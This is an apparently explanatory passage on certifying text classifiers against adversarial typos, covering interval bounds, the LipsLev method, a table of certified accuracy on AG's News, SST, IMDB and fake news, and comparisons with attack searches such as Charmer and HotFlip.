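The calculated range always contains the true range but can be too wide, because the calculation treats the units in a layer as independent. Suppose two units $a$ and $b$ each range from 0 to 1, and the next unit computes $2a - b$. The calculated range is −1 to 2, but if $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the true range is only 0 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in an ordinarily trained network the final range is usually too wide to prove anything. Training on the worst output in the range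 makes the network's ranges narrower.

On AG's News, this training guaranteed the correct label for 87.1% of stories and lowered accuracy on unaltered ones by about two percentage points. However, typos were limited to one neighbouring key per letter, so a story had at most 722 versions with a single typo. Allowing any character, along with insertions and deletions, raises the maximum to 85,686.

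In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a method called LipsLev to certify classifiers against this wider set of edits. It uses the margin $g$, the correct class's score minus another class's score. If one character edit can change $g$ by at most $G$, then up to $\lfloor g / G \rfloor$ edits ($g / G$ rounded down) cannot make the other class score higher than the correct one. For example, if $g = 2.3$ and $G = 1$, no two edits can change the label to that class.

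They calculate $G$ by multiplying a limit for each layer:

$$G = \lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}} \rVert \cdot \prod_i M(K^{(i)}) \cdot M(E).$$

The first factor compares the output weights of the two classes. Each $M(K^{(i)})$ is the most a layer of filters can magnify a change, and the last factor, $M(E)$, is the furthest one edit can move the embeddings. In one experiment on SST, ordinary training gave $G = 129.1$, and no sentence had a margin large enough for a guarantee. LipsLev divides each layer's output by the layer's limit, so $G$ is at most 1. This lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 87.2% to 66.6%.

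For each dataset, the table gives the results for the version of LipsLev that certified the most texts against one edit. For comparison, the third column shows how many texts kept the correct label when the researchers tried every possible edit.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One edit, every edit tried | One edit, certified | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
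| SST | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB film reviews | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake news | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

LipsLev fails to certify many texts that are safe, including more than a third of the AG's News stories that withstood every single-character edit. LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per story, while trying every edit takes 29 seconds. Its results on fake news are much better, probably because the articles are long and one character matters less, but they cover only 50 articles.

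Charmer reduced accuracy on AG's News to 62.20%, very close to the 62.07% found by exhaustive search. When Huang and colleagues tested their HotFlip-trained model, HotFlip missed damaging typos in nearly half of the SST sentences. The models and the allowed edits differ, and finding one edit is easier than finding three, but a good search that runs the model on its candidates can evidently come close to the worst case for a single edit.

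Part of the lost accuracy may come from requiring a certified classifier to give a sentence the same label before and after an edit, even when the edit reverses the opinion. A single edit can do this by changing "not" to "now". Huang and colleagues' keyboard rule allows fewer such changes, and LEAF's rule against new words excludes them.

Neither method covers current language models. Huang and colleagues tested networks with only a few layers, and LipsLev's main results come from classifiers with a single layer of filters. In a subword model, one edit can change several tokens, and no one has worked out how far that can move the embeddings. Standard transformers also have no finite limit on how much they can magnify a small change in their input.
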